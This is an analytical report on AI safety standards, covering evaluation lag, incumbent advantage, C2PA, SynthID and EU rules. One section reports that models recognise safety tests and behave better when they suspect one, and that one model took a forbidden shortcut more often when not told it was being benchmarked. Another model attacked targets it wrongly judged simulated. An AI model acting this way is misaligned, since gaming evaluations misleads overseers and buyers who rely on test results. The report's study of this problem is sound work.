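Researchers also disagree about what safety tests should count as harm. Li and colleagues cite a review of 210 safety benchmarks, in which the developers of 94% acknowledged uncertainty about how to label their own questions. They think this uncertainty makes standards imposed from above hard to sustain, and would rather start with a theory and revise the test as evidence comes in from real use. That approach would suit a test for hate speech, whose vocabulary changes constantly. The argument is less convincing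 for reporting rules, because evaluators can agree to disclose how many attempts a model had without agreeing on what counts as hateful.

The opposite complaint is that standards arrive too late. The ISO version of C2PA's specification was on a fast track in January 2025 but was still a draft eighteen months later. In that time OpenAI released at least five flagship models (GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5). The pace is even faster across the industry. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers more than 30 leading systems that the institute studied in two years, or more than one a month.

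The delay continues after a standard is published, because auditors then have to learn to apply it. ISO/IEC 42001 came out in December 2023, but *LAAF* (2026) notes that accredited certification began only in 2024–2025 and that evidence of adoption is still limited. Anthropic received its certificate 13 months after the standard's publication.

How much the delay matters depends on what the standard covers. A signature on a picture works the same way whichever model made the picture, so C2PA's format can remain useful after five new models. So can rules about who signs off a risk assessment, but a fixed pass mark for hacking skill might be useless after one. Standards bodies can reduce the problem by putting the parts that seldom change in a formal standard and leaving the test questions and pass marks to a group that can revise them quickly. C2PA already does this to some extent. It published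 two new versions of its specification in early 2026 while the ISO draft was waiting.

### When a model recognises the test

Even an up-to-date test may fail if the model knows that it is taking one. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reports that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Considering the possibility isn't the same as being sure of it, or as behaving differently because of it. But if a model does behave differently, a standard test can rank products in the wrong order. Here is an example with invented numbers:

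| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Bad behaviour in real use | 10% | 3% |
| Bad behaviour when the model recognises a test | 1% | 3% |
| Test result if the model recognises 96% of cases | 1.4% | 3% |

A buyer who relied on the test would choose Model A, which behaves badly more than three times as often in real use. Repeating the test wouldn't correct the error, because the model behaves differently when it is being tested. Standardisation could make this worse, since models can more easily learn to recognise a test that every developer uses in the same format.

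The evidence on whether models behave differently when they know they are being tested is mixed. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task with an obvious forbidden shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57% to 53%. The author did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

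In an OpenAI study, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found instead that safety tests made all six models they examined look less safe than they were in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it the test's true purpose changed its results a lot, and telling it a false purpose changed them a lot in the opposite direction. The two studies may agree more than they seem to, because the line that affected Fable 5.2 also hinted at what the benchmark measured.

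A model can also be wrong about whether it is being tested. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the British hacking exercise in a simulation and found that Mythos 5 often decided, for invalid reasons, that the people it was attacking were simulated. Mythos 5 also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. Tests of other companies' models gave similar results.

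Evaluators have proposed several remedies:

- **Make tests look like real use.** GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of OpenAI's simulated conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ones and almost 100% of traditional tests. A newer model might be harder to fool.
- **Measure the effect.** cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, asks the company to report how much its models' behaviour changes when they suspect a test. Anthropic found signs that this suspicion had shaped a choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 32–36% for three earlier models. According to cheema, it gave little indication of whether those choices made the model look safer or less safe.
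- **Count bad behaviour anyway.** Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating it as important evidence even when the model thinks its victims are simulated.
- **Look beyond the test.** *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* suggests that outside assessors examine a model during training, before release and in use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) similarly combines fixed tests with monitoring, simulated deployment and attempts to expose hidden problems.

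The easiest requirement to add to a standard would be measuring how much a model's score changes when it is given cues that reveal a test's purpose. Evaluators could run each test with and without the cues, then publish both scores. If the scores differed widely, buyers would have reason not to rely on either. Similar scores could still be unreliable, because a model that recognised the test without the cues might behave the same way both times.

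Realistic tests are harder to standardise because the most realistic conversations are private, and a shared public set could become familiar to models. The British institute found that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. OpenAI's simulation sometimes relies on a model's written reasoning to spot bad behaviour. If that reasoning becomes less informative, both the forecast and the later check against real use could miss the same failure.

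## Does standardisation entrench incumbents?

A standard can favour incumbents, companies that already hold a strong position, if it costs smaller rivals more in proportion to their size, is based on methods the incumbents already use, depends on technology they own, or comes from a body where they have more influence. In AI, there is good evidence of unequal costs and unequal influence, but not yet of a safety standard changing any company's market share.

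### How a costly rule can help a company that pays it

Much of the cost of meeting a standard is fixed, because a developer with ten customers needs much the same paperwork as one with ten million. Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025) interviewed 23 organisations for *European AI Standards* about the standards that CEN and CENELEC are drafting for high-risk AI systems, such as those in medical devices. AI providers expected to spend about €100,000 a year on compliance staff, plus 10–20% of their founders' or managers' time. Companies in legal technology reported annual costs of €200,000–300,000.

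The table shows these costs as a share of revenue for three imaginary developers:

| Annual revenue | Cost of €100,000 a year | Cost of €300,000 a year |
|---|---|---|
| €2 million | 5% | 15% |
| €50 million | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| €10 billion | 0.001% | 0.003% |

The largest developer would probably have more products to check, but even €10 million a year would be only 0.1% of its revenue.

These estimates call for some caution. The companies were predicting their own costs and would benefit from lighter rules. Kilian is on the board of the German AI industry association and runs a company that tests AI systems. The figures also don't separate the cost of the standards from the cost of the law. Without standards, a startup would still have to comply with the AI Act, and might have to pay for its own legal opinions and invent its own tests.

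An incumbent can profit from a rule that costs it money, as Steven Salop and David Scheffman explained in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983). Suppose a compulsory safety test costs every developer €1 million a year. That is 10 cents per subscriber for a developer with 10 million subscribers and €20 per subscriber for one with 50,000. If the small developer raises its annual price by €20, it might lose 30,000 subscribers to the large one. At €50 a year from each, the large developer would gain €1.5 million, or €500,000 after paying for the test. A leading company's willingness to pay for a standard is therefore poor evidence that the standard is worth having.

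Lawmakers can limit the advantage that standards give incumbents by exempting small companies from the main duties, as California's testing and marking laws do. The EU's marking rule has no such exemption, so small image generators have to pay for marking in Europe even if they are exempt in California.

### When a steel company packed the vote

The best-known American case about abuse of a standards body is *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1988. It concerned conduit, the tubing that carries electrical wires through walls. Nearly all conduit was steel until 1980, when Indian Head began to sell a plastic version that was cheaper to install. The company asked the National Fire Protection Association, a private body, to approve plastic conduit in its electrical code. Many state and local governments copied this code into law, and many insurers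 refused to cover buildings that didn't follow it.

An expert panel approved the proposal, which then needed a simple majority at the association's annual meeting. Allied Tube, the largest American producer of steel conduit, agreed with other steel companies to fill the meeting with new members. Together they recruited 230 people and paid more than $100,000 in fees and expenses. Allied recruited 155 of them, including the wife of a sales director. Group leaders used walkie-talkies and hand signals to tell the recruits when to vote.

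The meeting rejected plastic conduit by 394 votes to 390. If all 230 recruits voted as instructed, the proposal would have passed by 390 to 164 without them. The association found that the steel companies had got around its rules but hadn't broken them. A jury nevertheless found Allied liable under antitrust law and set damages at $3.8 million, which the law triples to $11.4 million.

Allied argued that it was only trying to influence legislation, which American antitrust law generally allows. The Supreme Court rejected this defence because the association was a private body whose members included competitors with money at stake. A company that openly lobbies Congress for a rule that hurts its rivals therefore faces much less legal risk than one that manipulates a private committee to get the same rule.

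The dispute also resembles arguments about AI because the safety concern was partly genuine. A standard can address a real danger and still keep a competitor out for years. Scientists had reason to worry that burning plastic conduit would release toxic fumes in tall buildings, and the jury found that Allied acted partly from a sincere belief that the product was unsafe. The association approved plastic conduit for low buildings in its 1984 code and for all buildings in 1987.

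### Safeguards against packing

The Supreme Court accepted that private safety standards can help competition if they rest on expert judgement and the procedure keeps interested members from biasing the result. Standards bodies use several safeguards for this purpose:

| Safeguard | Example | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One vote per company | C2PA counts a company and the businesses it controls as one member | Allied companies can still vote together |
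| Attendance requirement | C2PA counts only members who attended at least half of the last four meetings | Favours companies that can spare staff |
| Limits on any one interest group | The American National Standards Institute's rules for the bodies it accredits | Someone has to decide which group a consultant belongs to |
| National votes | CEN and CENELEC | A multinational can join several national bodies |
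| Public comment | CEN and CENELEC | Commenters don't get a vote |

Allied's plan would have failed under C2PA's rules, because its 155 recruits would have had at most one vote between them and nobody could have joined just for the decisive meeting. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) explains that any stakeholder in a member country can comment on a draft standard without joining the national body. This helps a small developer that finds a specific mistake, but it helps less if the developer objects to the whole approach, because a committee has already spent months or years on the draft.

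### Who writes Europe's AI standards?

Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) tried to count who sits on JTC 21, the CEN-CENELEC committee writing standards for the AI Act. The group, which campaigns against corporate influence, relied mainly on LinkedIn because the committee doesn't publish its members' names. It found 143 people:

| Affiliation | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
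| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Other | 29 | 20% |

Companies and consultancies made up 55% of the experts identified, but that doesn't mean a few technology giants were in control. More than half the corporate representatives worked for European companies, in sectors including telecoms and medical devices. Nearly a quarter, about a dozen people, worked for American companies, and roughly as many experts came from civil society. The count missed people who don't publicise their membership. The European Commission estimated that more than 200 experts took part.

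The group's interviews are stronger evidence of unequal influence than its count. An officer in one national committee said that about twenty people followed the work and at most five wrote the text. A multinational can join the national body of each country where it has a branch, and those bodies' delegations vote on drafts. One expert described hearing similar opinions from people from seven countries, then discovering that "they all have the same line manager." Microsoft employees regularly led at least three national delegations, although they had to present the position their national committee had agreed.

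Few of the small companies that Kilian and colleagues spoke to took an active part in writing standards, mostly because they lacked the time or knowledge, and several thought the process favoured large corporations.

The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) defended the process by citing the committee's code of conduct, which lists transparency as a principle. But according to Corporate Europe Observatory, the same code forbids participants from revealing who else attended or who they work for. That makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether a company has filled a meeting with its own people. The group later complained to the European Ombudsman, whose inquiry required the Commission to explain how it ensures transparency and accountability.

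A dispute over ISO/IEC 42001 shows how incumbents can shape a standard and how others can resist. According to an expert on the committee, large American companies pushed for Europe to adopt this international standard as its rule on quality management. A Microsoft employee had edited the standard. Companies that already followed it would have had little to change, while others would have had to reorganise their work around it.

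The committee decided instead to go through the text line by line and depart from it where European law required. The European Commission agreed that the standard was unsuitable as it stood, partly because it treats risk as a danger to the organisation rather than to people's health, safety and rights. So the attempt largely failed, but the argument delayed the work by more than a year. Such a delay is harder on a startup, which has less money to prepare for rules it hasn't seen.

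### Weak rules and heavy paperwork

Critics accuse incumbents of wanting strict standards that small rivals can't afford, but also of wanting weak standards that let them continue as before. These accusations are hard to reconcile, because weak standards should be cheap for small companies too. Corporate Europe Observatory mostly makes the second accusation.

*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) examines regulatory capture, in which an industry bends regulation to serve itself instead of the public. The 17 experts interviewed for the study worried mainly about the United States having no AI regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that overemphasised some goals. Fifteen said that companies influenced policy by setting the agenda, and 13 mentioned advocacy such as lobbying. The study reports experts' opinions about American policy in general and doesn't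 measure what happened in any standards committee.

A standard could be both weak on safety and expensive to meet. For example, a process standard might require long records but set no limit on harmful behaviour. It would change little at a company with a large compliance department, but a five-person startup might have to hire someone to write the records. Standards that set a required result and let companies choose how to reach it would be less likely to have this effect, though small companies would need an affordable way to prove they had achieved it.

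### What membership buys

C2PA's fees are low for a large company. Under an earlier version of its membership agreement, a seat on the steering committee cost $27,000 a year, general membership cost $5,000 and contributors paid nothing. In a copy of the October 2025 version, the top fee is $35,000. Paying members must also join the Linux Foundation, which charges separately.

C2PA (2025) offers steering membership, the most influential kind, by invitation only, so money alone can't buy it. General members can vote in the working groups that write the specification. Contributors can join the groups open to them, but can't vote when a group fails to reach consensus. The steering committee gives final approval to the specification.

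In November 2026, C2PA listed 11 steering members, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. If all 11 can vote, a contested decision needs nine votes, because the threshold is three-quarters. Any three of those five AI companies could block a change, but all five would need four more votes to pass one. The other six members include the BBC and Sony, whose interests often differ from those of AI developers. A small company can make a technical argument for free but can't stop a change that the steering members want.

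The Frontier Model Forum is much more exclusive, since it admits only companies that can build frontier models. *Advancing frontier AI safety and security*, a Forum publication, says the Forum's technical report on testing for dangerous capabilities describes "emerging industry practices", which in effect means the practices of its own members. California requires large developers to explain how they use industry-consensus best practices, so a newcomer that grew large enough might have to justify departing from methods its competitors had chosen.

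Testing standards could plausibly favour incumbents by requiring expensive tests, such as trials that compare novices with and without a model's help. Several leading developers already run these trials. But the Forum's guidance is voluntary, and the California law lets developers use other methods. The danger would be greater if the standards authority that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are planning required such trials before release without letting smaller developers help write the rule.

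### The price of C2PA certification

C2PA's specification is free, but companies may have to pay for the certificate that makes other software trust their signatures. C2PA lets certificate authorities set their own prices.

At least one certificate company, SSL, now charges nothing for a basic certificate. In *Free C2PA Claim Signing Certificates*, its chief executive, Grove, warned that high prices would create "a standard that only enterprises can fully participate in." SSL therefore introduced free one-year certificates in mid-2026 for products that need only the lower of C2PA's two security levels. It hopes some users will later buy its paid services, so the offer may not last, but for now the price of the certificate itself needn't keep a small developer out.

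Preparing for certification still takes work. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *C2PA conformance program* tells applicants to document how their product stores signing keys and guards against misuse. Shanley (2026), in *Why C2PA signing requires more than an SDK*, adds that companies must keep up with changes to the specification. His employer, DigiCert, sells a service that handles this, so it has a reason to emphasise the difficulty, but its advice is consistent with C2PA's release of two new versions in early 2026.

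Volunteers who write free software may have more trouble. SSL's *Sign content credentials that travel with every photo, video and document* states that the company checks an organisation's identity before issuing a certificate, and an informal group of programmers may not have a registered organisation. They can still write credentials, but other software may show the source of their signatures as unknown.

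Trust Over IP's *The C2PA Conformance Program* (2025) names C2PA's steering committee as the governing authority for its certification programme. A startup that makes an image generator therefore depends on a programme that competitors such as Google and OpenAI help to govern. Published requirements and a public list of approved products would make blatant discrimination fairly easy to spot. A slow review would be harder to challenge, because the cause might just be a staff shortage.

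### Google as owner of a shared watermark

Google owns SynthID, a watermarking technology that other companies use. Massin wrote that Google was working with other AI companies to promote "industry-wide adoption" of tools that use it. If that succeeded, Google could charge its rivals more, improve the watermark for its own products first, or refuse to supply a competitor.

A company that wanted to stop using SynthID could fairly easily put a different watermark on new pictures. But its old pictures would still carry SynthID, and the EU's marking code requires a company that replaces its detector to ensure that the new one recognises old marks. Google's bargaining power could therefore grow as its partners mark more pictures.

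C2PA's agreement guards against a similar problem with patents. Without that protection, a member could wait until every camera maker had adopted the specification and then demand payment for a patent essential to it. Under the agreement's royalty-free options, a member that wants to withhold a patent must say so before final approval, which gives other members a chance to design around it. A member normally can't withhold a patent that covers its own contribution. The agreement doesn't bind outsiders who own relevant patents.

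Massin's announcement names Google's partners but not the terms on which they use SynthID, so outsiders can't judge how well those terms protect the partners. Google's leverage is somewhat limited because it has signed the EU code, which requires free access to detectors, and because its partners can use Content Credentials as well. Google has much less control over text watermarking, because it has published the method and Anthropic runs its own version with its own keys. Nothing public so far suggests that Google has used SynthID to harm a competitor.

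### Can open-weight developers comply?

People who run an open-weight model can skip the watermarking step, so a rule requiring permanent marks would favour companies that keep their models on their own servers, even if that was not the intent.

Building a watermark into an image generator makes the mark harder, but not impossible, to remove. In *The Stable Signature*, Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues (2023) retrained the part of a generator that produces the final picture, so that every picture carried a watermark without a separate step. In their tests, further retraining to remove the mark tended to spoil the pictures. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) then found a way to remove it while keeping the pictures' quality, which they describe in *Stable Signature is Unstable*.

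European law requires robust marks only as far as is technically feasible, and it places the duty on whoever offers the AI system to users. According to the European Commission, companies that supply models or marking tools can also sign the code to help others comply, although the law doesn't require them to mark anything. Black Forest Labs, Meta and Mistral, which have all released open-weight models, have signed it.

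Open-weight developers can meet the current marking rules, but someone who runs a model at home can still make unmarked pictures. Regulators can either accept this gap or restrict open-weight models. California will move slightly towards restriction in January 2027, when sites that host models must stop knowingly offering systems that don't add the required marks. If a site removed models whenever it was unsure whether they complied, small developers that rely on it could lose their main way of reaching users.

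A testing standard that requires monitoring after release would favour closed developers. A developer can test an open-weight model as thoroughly as any other before release, but can't monitor or repair people's copies afterwards. Such a requirement would be hard to justify for an image generator with few dangerous uses. But if a model could help someone make a biological weapon, being unable to recall it makes it riskier, and it may be reasonable for a rule to take that into account even if incumbents benefit.

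### How small companies can gain

A common standard can also save a small supplier money by replacing each customer's separate demands. Suppose every hospital considering a startup's chatbot sends its own safety questionnaire, which takes 40 hours to answer. With 20 hospitals, that is 800 hours. If one certificate took 500 hours to earn and every hospital accepted it, the startup would save 300 hours. With only five hospitals, the questionnaires would take 200 hours, so the certificate would add 300 hours of work. Growing companies are thus more likely to benefit than very new ones.

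A certificate may also help an unknown company more than it helps Google, which customers already recognise. The interviews by Kilian and colleagues only partly support this argument. Established companies in healthcare and legal technology thought regulation could increase trust, but newer ones were more worried that standards would slow them down.

Free specifications and software reduce the cost of entering the market. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Raising the bar for trust* describes open-source tools that developers can use to add Content Credentials. Without them, each startup would have to design a signing system and then persuade platforms to read it, which only a very large company could realistically do. A shared marking format probably gives small companies access to more software than they could reach alone.

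About half of the roughly 190 organisations that had signed the EU's marking code by the end of July 2026 were small and new companies. This shows that many small companies think they can comply, but not what compliance costs them or how many others gave up. The total also includes organisations that only use AI, which have lighter duties. Some signatories sell marking tools, so the rule brings them customers. Startups and other small and medium-sized companies make up 99% of EU businesses, so half isn't an especially high share.

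### What happened after Europe's data protection law

The closest measured parallel to AI safety standards is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the EU began to enforce in May 2018. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) tracked more than 27,000 popular websites and their outside suppliers of services such as advertising and visitor statistics. A week after enforcement began, the websites used 15% fewer of these suppliers for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to drop small suppliers than large ones, so market concentration rose by 17%. Companies owned by Google and Facebook gained the most in relative terms.

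The overall effect had disappeared by the end of 2018, but it lasted in advertising, the category that regulators examined most closely. Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) found larger effects on phone apps. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, they studied 4.1 million apps in Google's store and concluded that GDPR drove out about a third of them and halved the number of new ones.

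These results make it plausible that AI rules will help large companies too, but the comparison fits some AI products better than others. A website could be held responsible for how its suppliers handled visitors' data, so dropping a little-known supplier reduced its own risk. Someone who buys an image generator has less reason to worry about how it signs its files. A hospital that buys a diagnostic system is more like the website, since a supplier's failure could cause the hospital serious legal trouble.

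The GDPR studies also measured the effect of a law, and standards might partly offset such an effect. If websites dropped small suppliers because they couldn't tell which ones complied, a trusted certificate might have persuaded them to keep some, but neither study tested this.

Attributing a change in market share to standards would be harder in AI, because the most capable models already require computing power that few companies can afford. Small companies that offer image generators are a better test. Researchers could compare how many leave the European market after the marking rule with how many leave markets that have no such rule. They could also check whether companies with access to free tools and certificates are more likely to stay.
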